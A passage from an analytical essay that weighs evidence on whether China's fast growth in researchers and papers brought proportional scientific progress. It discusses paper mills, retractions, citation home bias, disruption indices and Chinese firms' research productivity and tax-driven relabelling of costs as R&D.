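| Japan | 8.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| World total, millions of papers | 1.16 | 1.92 | 2.43 | 3.53 |

The United States published 37 percent more papers in 2024 than in 2002, but its share fell because other countries' output grew faster. Japan's output was flat. Between 2014 and 2023, China accounted for 51 percent of the growth in the world's papers and India for 13 percent.

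China's share of papers in 2021 was 18 percent in the Web of Science study, against 24 percent in the NCSES data. Tijssen and colleagues counted a paper as Chinese only if all its addresses were in mainland China, which leaves out papers Chinese scientists wrote with foreign colleagues.

China's papers probably grew so much faster than its workforce because its researchers used to publish much less than the world average in indexed journals and now publish slightly more. Around 2000 China had about 14 percent of the world's researchers but wrote only 6 or 7 percent of the papers. In 2023 it had about 25 percent of the researchers and wrote 29 percent of the papers. A country can close a gap like that only once, so the past ratio of paper growth to workforce growth is a poor guide to how much the next million Chinese researchers will publish.

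Counts differ on whether the world's output of papers has recently risen or fallen. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) found that output fell in its latest period, 2021 to 2023, after at least 40 years of growth, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025). In the Scopus data, output rose in each of those years.

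### How statisticians build the top 10 percent

To limit the effect of weak papers, statisticians often count only the most cited tenth of papers in each field and year, known as the top 10 percent papers. For example, they rank all the chemistry papers of 2022 by citations and credit each country with its share of the top tenth.

China averaged 84,392 natural science papers a year in the top 10 percent by citations between 2022 and 2024, using fractional counting, compared with 29,911 for the United States, 7,696 for Britain and 3,163 for Japan. These figures come from NISTEP's 2026 indicators, as summarised in *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. China first passed the United States in the 2021 edition of the indicators, according to JST's *Japan drops to 10th place*.

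Top 10 percent papers are always a tenth of the world's papers. If world output rises from 2 million to 3 million papers, the number of top papers rises from 200,000 to 300,000, even if nobody has discovered anything more. If every paper became twice as valuable but output stayed the same, the number of top papers would not change. Counting top papers can help compare countries, but it cannot show whether the world's science advanced.

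Weak papers can also inflate the number of papers in the most-cited tenth. If fraudulent firms add 300,000 uncited papers to 3 million genuine ones, the top tenth grows from 300,000 places to 330,000, and genuine papers fill the extra places. A country's count also rises with its output. A country whose papers are cited like the world average will have 10 percent of them in the top tenth, and if it doubles its output, it will have twice as many top papers. Japan has 4.8 percent of its papers in the top tenth. The ranking also depends on who does the citing, since scientists tend to favour work from their own country.

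### Cash rewards, promotion rules and paper mills

For many years Chinese universities paid staff cash bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals and counted such papers in promotion decisions. Such rules reward scientists for splitting one study into two papers, or for buying a paper. In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for papers and to stop treating the number of indexed papers as a direct measure of merit.

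Chinese output in the NCSES data grew faster after the reform, by 12.5 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, compared with 10 percent a year from 2014 to 2020. Much of the later growth came from hiring, since the number of researchers grew by more than 9 percent a year between 2020 and 2023. But papers per researcher also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the old rewards had produced a lot of padding and the reform had removed it. Universities may have kept their targets in other forms, or the bonuses may have mattered less than critics thought.

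Paper mills are firms that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper mill products and an equal number they presumed genuine. They ran the model on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 9.9 percent of them, including more than 170,000 from Chinese institutions, or 36 percent of all Chinese cancer papers. The flagged share also rose over time in the most prestigious tenth of journals.

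A flag means that a paper's wording resembles that of known fakes, which the researchers say does not prove misconduct. The model got 91 percent of its test cases right. If it wrongly flagged even 3 percent of genuine papers, more than 70,000 of its 261,000 flags would be mistakes. The presumed genuine papers came mostly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and four elite journals, with only 5 percent from mainland China, so the model might also have learned to recognise how ordinary Chinese laboratories write. The researchers added the Chinese and Taiwanese papers to guard against this, but it's hard to know whether they added enough.

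Cancer research also probably has a higher share of fake papers than most fields. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 percent for biology and medicine, and describe molecular cancer research as a field where data are simple to fake. But even if 36 percent of all Chinese papers in 2022 were fake and none were in 2003, genuine papers would still have multiplied by 6.5, while researchers multiplied by 3.1 to 5.2. Fraud on this scale would remove much of the excess growth in China's papers but would not reverse the result. Fake papers could change the world result more easily, because papers per researcher rose by only about 6 percent between 2007 and 2023, and a 3 percent share of fakes in 2023 would cancel half of that.

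### Retractions

Journals retract a paper when they find that readers should no longer rely on it. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions since 1997 and found a Chinese affiliation on 65 percent of them. Chinese organisations contributed to about 16.5 percent of the ten publishers' papers, so China's share of retractions was nearly four times its share of papers.

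The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it covers three decades of papers. China published little in the early years, and most retractions are recent. Publishers also differ greatly in how hard they look for papers to retract. Elsevier has retracted about 4 papers per 10,000, while Hindawi, which withdrew thousands of papers after Wiley bought it, has retracted 320 per 10,000. At Elsevier, the largest of the ten publishers, China's share of retractions is 1.9 times its share of papers.

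Saudi Arabia and Pakistan have more retractions per thousand papers than China. The *2025 Annual report* of RetractBASE, a Spanish database, gives rates of 4.8 for Saudi Arabia, 4.7 for Pakistan and 3.9 for China. *The collaboration paradox*, a preprint on Saudi research, gives a Saudi peak of 7.5 in 2022, compared with 3.9 for China and 2.3 for India. Worldwide, journals retract fewer than one paper in a thousand, according to the technology news site Slashdot.

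Jining First People's Hospital in Shandong province had more than 5 percent of its papers from 2014 to 2024 retracted. It disciplined 35 researchers for publication fraud in late 2021, during a government crackdown on paper mills. *Zooming Into Retractions*, by the manuscript-editing company Enago, reports that the government later launched a nationwide review that required universities to declare all their retractions.

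Removing every retracted paper would lower China's count by less than half a percent, so the number of bad papers that journals have not retracted matters more. NCSES partly corrects for these by excluding journals and conferences suspected of lacking real peer review. Between 2008 and 2023 this removed 13 percent of India's papers, 7 percent of China's and 1.5 percent of America's. The national shares in the table above already exclude these papers.

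### Whether quality rose too

If China had produced its extra papers mainly by padding, the average Chinese paper should have got worse. One test is the percentage of each country's papers that are among the world's most cited 1 percent in their field and year, which NCSES calculates. A country whose papers are cited like the world average scores 1 percent, however many it publishes.

| Percentage of a country's papers in the world's top 1 percent | 2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
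|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| United States | 1.87 | 1.95 | 1.68 |
| European Union | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Japan | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

China's score tripled while its output grew more than fourfold. This is strong evidence that the expansion was not mostly padding, since weak papers would have pulled the score down. India's score stayed flat until about 2015, then rose quickly along with its output. JST's *R&D Trends in Scientific Papers and Patent Statistics (2026)* (2025) contrasts this with China in the 2010s, where the number of papers grew first and highly cited work followed. It also finds no matching rise in Indian patents so far.

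The score still relies on citations, which authors can also inflate. Paper mills often cite papers they have produced, perhaps because clients pay for citations. China scores highest in the social sciences, at 3.3, but only about 1.5 percent of its papers are in that field. The high score probably reflects a small, unusual group of scholars who publish in English rather than Chinese leadership in the field. In the health sciences, where paper mills are a known problem, China scores 1.06, close to the world average, while the United States scores 1.86.

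Papers can also be judged by whether selective journals accept them, which depends on editors and reviewers instead of later citations. China's share of papers in top journals rose from nearly zero in 1980 to over 35 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 60 to about 25 percent, according to a commentary by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) on a working paper by Nagaraj and Yao. A Chinese government institute found a similar share, 35.2 percent, in 163 high-impact journals in 2024, according to *Nation's research productivity soars* (Li 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily.

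A country that submits more papers of the same quality will place more of them in top journals, so its share of the papers in those journals rises with volume. Dividing that share by the country's share of all papers removes most of this effect. In 2022 China had about 1.3 times as many papers in top journals as its total output would predict, and the United States about 1.8 times as many. The average American paper therefore still did better, but the average Chinese paper was no longer below the world average. The mix of fields affects both figures.

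### What proportional growth in papers would mean

The number of papers grew faster than the number of researchers at the world's universities, and much faster in China and India. Across the whole research workforce, the two grew at about the same rate. These comparisons are weak evidence about progress, even if no paper is fraudulent, because laboratories that duplicate each other's work can all publish it. The duplication parameter λ could therefore be well below 1 while papers per researcher stayed constant.

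The number of papers published each year has grown by about 5 percent a year since the 1950s, according to work that Tijssen and colleagues cite. After decades of steady growth, the accumulated stock of papers grows at about the same rate. If each paper added an equal amount to the stock of ideas, that stock would also grow by about 5 percent a year. Jones estimates that new ideas contribute about 1 percentage point a year to American growth. Either the average paper adds much less than it used to, or the number of papers measures something other than ideas.

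## Whether other scientists build on the added research

A new finding advances the frontier only if other people come across it, trust it and apply it in their own work. Jones's equation assumes that they do, because it treats A as one stock of ideas open to every researcher. A result that only a few colleagues in Shanghai read adds to the number of papers but hardly anything to A. Most evidence on use comes from citations, since scientists normally list the earlier work they rely on.

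### How often American chemists cite Chinese papers

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, asked whether American scientists cite a Chinese paper as often as an equally good paper from another country. They chose chemistry, one of China's strongest sciences. Among laboratory heads who published in 31 leading chemistry journals, they picked the 1 percent with the most papers there and dropped those working in the United States. That left 751 people, 156 of them in China, who had led 78,541 papers between 2000 and 2018.

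It was hard to decide which papers were equally good. Citations are the usual measure, but the economists were trying to explain American citations, and Chinese scientists cite each other heavily. They therefore counted only citations from outside the United States, and discounted those from the author's own country where there were abnormally many. They then matched Chinese papers with papers from other countries that had appeared in the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors and citations, and came from a laboratory head who had finished a doctorate at about the same time. This gave 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 others.

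They used PubMed, a US government index of medical and life science papers, to list the American papers that could plausibly have cited each paper in the sample. PubMed ranks papers by how similar their titles, abstracts and keywords are. Each sampled paper had about 12 later American papers on a similar topic, and on average 3.2 percent of these cited it. For a Chinese paper, the chance of being cited was 0.9 percentage points lower, a reduction of 28 percent.

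China's discount in chemistry did not shrink between 2000 and 2018, so it does not look like a temporary effect of being a newcomer. None of the other leading chemistry countries had a significant discount, and papers from Switzerland and Germany had premiums of 74 and 59 percent.

American inventors also used Chinese chemistry less, as measured by the scientific papers cited in their patents. The average Chinese chemistry paper received 0.083 citations from American patents, compared with 0.255 for papers from other foreign countries. Among the matched papers, the gap was 30 to 42 percent, depending on the method. These estimates are less precise than the main result because American patents cited only 13 percent of the papers in the sample.

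### Why American chemists cite them less

Qiu and colleagues think the most likely reason for the discount is that American chemists know less about Chinese work. The discount was less than half as large for Chinese laboratory heads who had trained in the United States. Among American scientists with Chinese names, the estimated discount was about half the average, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was any discount. The few Chinese chemists who specialised most narrowly faced no discount. Personal contact mattered everywhere. Past collaborators were 5 percentage points more likely to cite a paper, which more than doubles the usual chance.

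American chemists might also avoid Chinese results because they distrust them, as journals have retracted many Chinese papers. But the discount was not significantly larger in subfields with retractions. Prejudice against Chinese people also seems unlikely, because 40 chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China, mostly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, had no discount. The economists could not test for hostility to Chinese institutions, because their sample had no foreigners running laboratories in China.

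The matching may also have missed differences in quality, because it sorted papers into six broad citation bands and two papers in the same band can differ a lot. The Swiss and German premiums suggest that the matched papers still differed in something American chemists cared about. The smaller discount for people trained in the United States also fits this reading, because the Chinese students who went there were among the best. The behaviour of American scientists with Chinese names fits it less well, unless they were favouring people they knew. Qiu and colleagues also cite Fry and MacGarvie's study of early COVID-19 papers, which found that Chinese work received less attention than American work, with no sign that networks explained the difference.

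If American chemists don't know about good Chinese work, the knowledge exists, and more travel or better search tools could put it to use. If the Chinese papers are slightly worse in ways the matching missed, the added researchers produced less than their paper counts suggest, and better communication would not help.

Either way, the result roughly indicates how much weight to give Chinese research at the frontier. A 28 percent discount amounts to a weight of about 0.7, between the full and half weights used earlier to predict China's contribution. But that figure covers only American use of work by China's most productive chemists, and most of the researchers China added were not in that group.

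### How much of China's citation count comes from China

In *Paper tiger?* (2025), the same three economists, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, measured how much scientists in 20 fields favour work from their own country, known as home bias. They took 3.75 million articles published in 461 top journals between 2000 and 2021 and traced the 202 million citations those articles received from journals of every rank.

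A large country will receive many citations from its own scientists even if they have no preference for domestic work. The economists therefore assume, as a benchmark, that each country supplies citations in proportion to its papers. If Chinese scientists write 15 percent of the world's papers, they should supply about 15 percent of the citations to any country's work, including China's. Home bias is the actual share of home citations minus this expected share. By this measure China had the largest bias of any major country, and the largest in 18 of the 20 fields.

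The first and third columns of the table come from Qiu and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column shows how many times more often a domestic paper cites the country's top-journal work than a foreign paper does.

| | Home share of citations (%) | Expected share (%) | Home bias (points) | Actual ÷ expected | Home citing rate ÷ foreign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
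| China | 57.2 | 14.9 | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8 | 3.6 | 23.2 | 7.4 | about 10 |
| Iran | 24.8 | 1.6 | 23.2 | about 15 | about 20 |

After adjusting for distance, language and trends in each field, China's extra home share of citations was still 29 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the average country. China's home bias in trade in goods and services, by contrast, is among the lowest. Qiu and colleagues suspect that Chinese scientists cite senior colleagues who have influence over grants and promotions, but they did not test this.

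The corrected rankings count all foreign citations but scale home citations down to the expected number. China's papers had 16.9 million citations, second to the American 81 million. About 7.2 million came from abroad. Counting the 9.7 million home citations at 26 percent of their value brings the total to about 9.8 million, which puts China fourth, behind Britain and Germany. In citations per paper, the correction moved China from 14th to 20th.

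These rankings combine 22 years of papers. China published little in the early years, so the rankings understate its position by 2021. Chinese papers in top journals received an average of about 17 citations from abroad and American papers about 45, but the American papers were older on average and had more time to be cited.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a network of about 44 million papers and 1.8 billion citations, then randomly reshuffled the links to estimate how often Chinese papers would cite each other by chance. The reshuffling preserved the publication years and the number of references and citations each paper had. Chinese papers still cited each other more often than chance would predict, but the ratio of actual to expected citations had fallen for about 15 years, and for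 citations received it was low compared with other large countries. A Chinese government research programme helped to fund the study.

Much of the disagreement arises because one study subtracts the expected share from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a country goes from 5 to 25 percent of the world's papers while its home share of citations rises from 35 to 60 percent. The difference between actual and expected grows from 30 to 35 points, but the ratio falls from 7 to 2.4. Each measure also has a ceiling that depends on the country's share of papers. A country with a quarter of the world's papers cannot have a ratio above 4, while India, with a smaller share, could reach about 28.

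The citing rates in the last column of the table avoid this problem. They put China well above the United States but below India and Iran. China's 7.6 is probably too high, because the expected share is an average over two decades, while most citations to Chinese papers came in recent years, when China published much more. If the expected share were 22 percent, the figure would be about 4.7, still around twice the American one. The reshuffled network accounts for this timing better because it keeps the publication years fixed, but it doesn't adjust for fields. Chinese materials scientists may cite Chinese papers because much of the best work in materials science is Chinese.

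Home citations can reflect real use. A Chinese engineer who builds on a Chinese paper and then makes a discovery advances knowledge as much as anyone else. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to link papers on related topics, so some are probably made out of courtesy.

### Two groups of highly cited papers

Japan's NISTEP found a similar division when it examined who cites the top 10 percent papers of the 25 countries that produce the most of them, according to Science Japan's *Science and Technology Indicators 2024* (2024). One group of countries drew a large share of its citations from the G7 and other OECD countries, while the other drew a large share from China and developing countries. China supplied 62 percent of the citations to its own top papers. About 70 percent of the citations to papers from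 Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia came from the same country, China or other developing countries. Japan ranks 13th in top 10 percent papers, but 9th if only American citations count.

If the two groups read different papers, they draw on partly separate stocks of ideas, and each will sometimes repeat work the other has already done. Adding researchers would then produce less progress than we would expect from the total number of researchers. But the groups might also form because countries specialise. China's highly cited work is concentrated in materials science, engineering and chemistry, and a country that does a lot of materials science will cite China often whatever its politics.

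Joint research is one way for results to cross between the groups. Papers with authors in both China and the United States rose from 7,452 in 2005 to 45,181 in 2017, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019). *An Age of Disentangled Research?* (Martins and Schwaag Serger, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) reports that the number began to stagnate and fall around 2018, with a steep drop in materials science. Joint work in the arts, humanities and social sciences was still growing.

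Other countries did not follow the American pattern. The number of joint papers between China and the European countries that Martins and Schwaag Serger studied had not fallen by 2022, though there were signs of a coming decline in Britain and of stagnation in Germany. Chinese collaboration with Japan, South Korea and the leading research countries of Africa and Latin America was still rising. Martins and Schwaag Serger expected European collaboration with China to fall later, as governments and universities tightened their rules.

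In the chemistry study, having an American co-author did not make other Americans significantly more likely to cite a Chinese paper, but past collaborators cited it far more often. Fewer joint projects would therefore probably mean the loss of individual American readers rather than a general collapse in the attention Chinese work receives. Cao and colleagues also found that Chinese scientists who returned home kept publishing with people in the countries they had left.

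### Whether crowded fields turn over more slowly

Even trusted work may go unread if there is too much of it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when thousands of papers appear at once, readers cope by relating them to a few famous papers, and new ideas compete so intensely that none gains a following. They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

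In larger fields, the most cited papers received a bigger share of citations. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the share going to the less cited half fell from 44 to just over 20 percent. The ranking of the most cited papers also changed more slowly in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured the correlation between the rankings of a field's 50 most cited papers in consecutive years, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

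Part of this stability may come simply from larger citation counts. In a small field, a famous paper may collect a few dozen citations a year, so chance alone can reshuffle the top 50. In a huge field, the leading papers collect hundreds, so their order is steadier even if readers behave the same way.

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaced the work it built on or added to it. The index is an average over later papers that cite the paper or its references. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 50 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the index is (30 − 50)/100, or −0.2. An index of +1 means that every later paper cited the paper in place of its references, and −1 means that every later paper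 cited them together.

The table shows the percentages Chu and Evans estimated for fields of different sizes, with the number of papers each implies.

| Papers in the field per year | Papers with a score above zero | Papers in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% (490) | 8.8% (88) |
| 10,000 | 27% (2,700) | 3.6% (360) |
| 100,000 | 13% (13,000) | 0.6% (600) |

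Chu and Evans conclude that too many papers may slow fundamental progress. In their data, the share of papers that are disruptive falls steeply as a field grows, but the number rises. A field with 100 times as many papers has about 27 times as many disruptive ones and 7 times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers stood for researchers and disruptive papers for new ideas, the duplication parameter λ would be about 0.7, or 0.4 counting only highly disruptive papers. Both substitutions are crude, but the data show diminishing returns, not that extra papers reduce the total number of disruptive ones.

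The comparison has other weaknesses. Fields grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on its classics for reasons unrelated to size. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they accept that they cannot rule out other causes with their data. They also note that progress may now happen in subfields too small for their categories to separate. Size also affects the index directly, because in a big field more later papers cite a new paper's references without citing the paper itself. This moves every score towards zero and leaves fewer papers in the extreme 5 percent.

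### The dispute over falling disruptiveness

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Park, Leahey and Funk used the same index to test whether science as a whole had become less disruptive. They scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, according to *Pandora's Box* (2023), a column in a psychiatry journal, and repeated the analysis on four other databases. The average score fell in every major field.

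China's expansion cannot have caused the decline, which began decades before China published much. But it seems to fit the idea that adding researchers yields less and less, which is why a technical argument about how to measure the decline has drawn so much attention.

Holst and colleagues made the main objection in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). Databases list some papers with no references, often because nobody recorded them. Such a paper gets the maximum score of +1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't show later papers citing its references. If older records are missing references more often than newer ones, the average score will fall over time even if science has not changed.

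The average disruptiveness score is sensitive to the share of papers without recorded references. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk's statistical model gives these papers a score 0.69 higher than others. After this adjustment, papers from 1969 scored only about 0.013 lower than those from the start of the data. A fall of 2 percentage points in the share of papers without references would lower the average by about the same amount.

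The two sides published their latest exchange in *Nature* in August 2026. The critics now claimed that such records can "partially" drive the decline, a weaker claim than the one in the title of their 2024 paper. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied that a large decline remained when they reran the analysis with the critics' own data, index, exclusions and statistical model. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the remaining decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

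The two sides still disagree about the data. Park says that SciSciNet, a free database that the critics partly relied on, has far more papers without references than the Web of Science, which his team used. Holst says that his team also reconstructed the Web of Science sample and got the same result, but Funk says the reconstruction was incorrect. Few outsiders can check, because the Web of Science is not openly available. Since the decline still appeared in a test on the critics' terms, missing references probably explain only part of it.

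Like missing references, longer reference lists can distort the index. Scientists who cite more papers are more likely to cite at least one of a new paper's references, which lowers the new paper's score whatever its merits. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) list seven studies that question how researchers define or apply the index. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Newig and thirteen colleagues argue that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. On that view, a falling score could be good news, since it might mean that scientists were reading each other's work more carefully.

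The same doubts apply to evidence in China's favour. Deng and colleagues used a version of the index that scores each link between a paper and its references separately. They found that Chinese papers had increasingly broken with earlier work since 2000 and were approaching the scores of American papers. If the index measures originality, this suggests that the added Chinese researchers were doing more than filling in details.

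### What citations measure

Citations are good evidence that scientists know each other's work, fair evidence that they use it, and weaker evidence that one result depended on another. In the chemistry study, only 14 percent of the American papers that cited the matched papers were close to them in topic by PubMed's measure. The others may have borrowed a method from a neighbouring subfield or cited a famous name to please a reviewer. Qiu and colleagues excluded these other papers to measure real use more accurately, but doing so probably also removed some genuine borrowing.

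The world's total citations rise with the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, so they can't be used to tell whether science is advancing faster, and neither can a count of top 10 percent papers. Citations also don't measure how much an idea is worth. A paper that lets every chemical plant use 1 percent less energy might collect as many as a paper that describes a handy piece of software. Researchers stop citing the most useful results once everyone knows them. And citations miss most of what Chinese companies do, though companies account for most of the country's research spending. An engineer who improves a battery has little reason to publish the method, and a rival who copies it has no reason to cite anyone.

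## What Chinese firms got for their added research

Company accounts record how much a firm spent on research and how fast it grew, which citations don't measure. If extra research brought proportional progress, firms that multiplied their research should have grown much faster.

### Growth per unit of research

Bloom and co-authors had found that research productivity in the United States halved about every 13 years. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity*, tested whether it had also fallen in China and Germany. For China they used the 3,947 companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges between 2001 and 2019, which had a median of 1,775 employees. For Germany they used an annual innovation survey of 64,902 firms from 1992 to 2017, with a median of 31 employees.

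They started from a simple form of the idea production function, applied to each firm:

growth of the firm = research productivity × effective researchers

They measured each firm's research productivity as its average growth over a decade divided by its average number of effective researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. They did the same for the next decade, converted the change into a yearly rate, and averaged the rates across firms, giving more weight to those with more researchers. If a firm grows by 10 percent a year with 100 effective researchers, and still by 10 percent with 700 a decade later, its research productivity has fallen to a seventh of its former level, or by about 18 percent a year.

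Nobody can observe a firm's stock of ideas, so Boeing and Hünermund used sales, employment, sales per worker and stock market value as stand-ins for output. Few German firms in the survey have a stock market value, so for Germany they replaced that measure with sales of new products.

| Measure of output | Firms | Effective researchers, % a year | Research productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
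| China: sales | 516 | +21.4 | −27.3 |
| China: employment | 332 | +24.0 | −15.4 |
| China: sales per worker | 480 | +21.0 | −23.1 |
| China: stock market value | 601 | +21.2 | −29.3 |
| Germany: sales | 1,121 | +3.8 | −7.8 |
| Germany: employment | 1,317 | +2.8 | −7.0 |
| Germany: sales per worker | 966 | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| Germany: sales of new products | 230 | +4.9 | −3.7 |

Research productivity fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year in China, enough to halve it in about three years, and by 5.2 percent a year in Germany, enough to halve it in 13 or 14 years.

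Most of the fall in Chinese firms' research productivity came from the growth in research. The effective number of researchers grew by an average of 21.9 percent a year, or about sevenfold in a decade. If the firms had kept growing at the same pace, their research productivity would have fallen by 18 percent a year. The rest of the fall came from the firms' slower growth.

The figure of 23.8 percent is hard to believe as a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, research productivity falls each year by β times the growth rate of TFP. With TFP growing by, say, 3 percent a year, β would have to be about 9, compared with about 3 for the American economy. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the figure. They found that research productivity fell by only 7.3 percent a year between 2010–14 and 2015–19, which gives a β of about 2.5 by the same calculation. They take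 the slower fall as a sign that China is converging on the global research frontier.

### Why the early years look so productive

In the 2000s, Chinese firms did little research and grew fast for other reasons, so dividing their growth by their research gives a very high figure for research productivity. Suppose a firm grew by 10 percent a year, with 8 percentage points from adopting foreign technology and 2 from the work of 100 researchers. A decade later it has 700 researchers, who contribute 4 points, while adoption contributes 3. Total growth has fallen from 10 to 7 percent, so Boeing and Hünermund's method would show research productivity falling to a tenth of its old level. The researchers' actual contribution per person fell to a little under 30 percent of its old level, a large drop but a much smaller one.

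Boeing and Hünermund's policy brief on the same results, *More R&D, less growth* (2020), attributes the Chinese fall partly to diminishing returns to catching up. A firm far behind the frontier can copy the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more research. The brief also attributes the fall to government policy that steers research towards self-sufficiency and national security. Its figures cannot separate the two explanations.

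The research input is also measured by spending rather than headcount. Effective researchers in the listed firms grew by more than 20 percent a year, while the number of researchers in China grew by 6 to 9 percent a year after 2003, depending on how one treats the change in definition. The gap exists partly because listed firms expanded their research faster than the country did, and partly because spending covers equipment and materials as well as salaries. If the firms' headcount had grown by 9 percent a year, research productivity per person would still have fallen by about 15 percent a year, which is less than the fall measured by spending.

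The sales calculation included only about one in eight of the listed firms. A firm had to appear at least three times in each decade, which excluded those that listed late. The remaining firms were older, and firms often grow more slowly as they age, regardless of their research. Boeing and Hünermund also dropped any decade in which a firm shrank on average, assuming that firms shrink for reasons unrelated to innovation. This probably hides some of the worst falls, because in a slowing economy more firms go from growing to shrinking than from shrinking to growing. But firms also grow for reasons unrelated to innovation, and the method counts all of that growth as a result of research.

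Sales growth depends on more than research. Chinese firms sold more in the 2000s partly because their customers were getting richer, so a slower market would make their research look worse. Research productivity fell almost twice as fast when growth was measured by stock market value as when it was measured by employment. The firms' employment growth did not slow at all, so the whole fall by that measure came from the rise in research.

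*Is there a slowdown in research productivity*, a later OECD essay on the same data, identifies two more problems. A firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors, which makes its research look more productive than it is for the economy as a whole. Firms also benefit from knowledge that spills over from others, so if those spillovers weakened, a firm's own research would appear to have become less productive. The second problem may be serious in China, where much of the spillover came from abroad and had to shrink as Chinese firms caught up.

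### Costs relabelled as research

Some of the added research may never have happened. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme called InnoCom, which cuts the profit tax of "high-tech" firms to 15 percent. The standard rate was 33 percent before 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. The 2008 reform set the minimum research spending needed to qualify at 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A large firm can therefore cut its tax bill by two fifths by raising its research spending from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales.

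Tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year show firms in each size group clustering right at their own threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, did not cluster until the reform ended those rates. Chen and colleagues estimated how many firms would have been at each level of spending without the tax cut and compared this with the actual numbers. They estimated that the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent among the large firms it affected, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones.

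Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with managers' salaries, travel and office equipment. Firms can easily relabel these other costs as research, and auditors have trouble spotting it. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at exactly the point where firms qualified. The drop for large firms was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report.

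Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to data on large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the research. They estimate that firms relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of reported research spending, ranging from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. In the model, only firms that the tax cut draws to the threshold have a reason to relabel, so the average should not apply to all of China's research spending. Some of the drop in administrative expenses may reflect more careful accounting of research that firms had not recorded before. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real research, their other estimates hardly changed.

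Relabelling affects Boeing and Hünermund's result only if the relabelled share of reported research rises, because a constant share would not change the growth rate of the input. If the listed firms had relabelled nothing in the first decade and 24.2 percent in the second, their real research would have grown by about 19 percent a year instead of 22, and research productivity would have fallen by about 22 percent a year instead of 24. Even if the share had risen to 42.3 percent, productivity would have fallen by about 20 percent a year.

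Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real research, which excludes other costs relabelled as research, raises its total factor productivity by 9 percent. That is in the middle of the 2 to 17 percent that earlier studies found, mostly in rich countries. They argue that other studies found a low return to Chinese research because those studies counted the relabelled costs. Their estimate also implies strongly diminishing returns, since each further 9 percent gain takes twice as much extra research as the last.

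The programme may have inflated the reported number of researchers too. It requires 10 percent of a firm's staff to be research workers, and Chen and colleagues note that tax authorities find it hard to verify what each employee does. A firm could therefore report a production engineer as a research worker. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this, but it is a reason for some caution about the growth in Chinese company researchers after 2008.

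### Whether research raised productivity

*From Imitation to Innovation* (König, Song and colleagues, 2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) compared Chinese manufacturers that did research with those that did not. It followed 123,368 firms from 2007 to 2012, of which 15 percent reported research spending in 2007. Among firms with the same initial TFP, industry, age and province, TFP grew about 3.6 percentage points a year faster in those that did research, which adds up to a lead of nearly 20 percent over five years. Firms that spent a larger share of their sales on research also did better.

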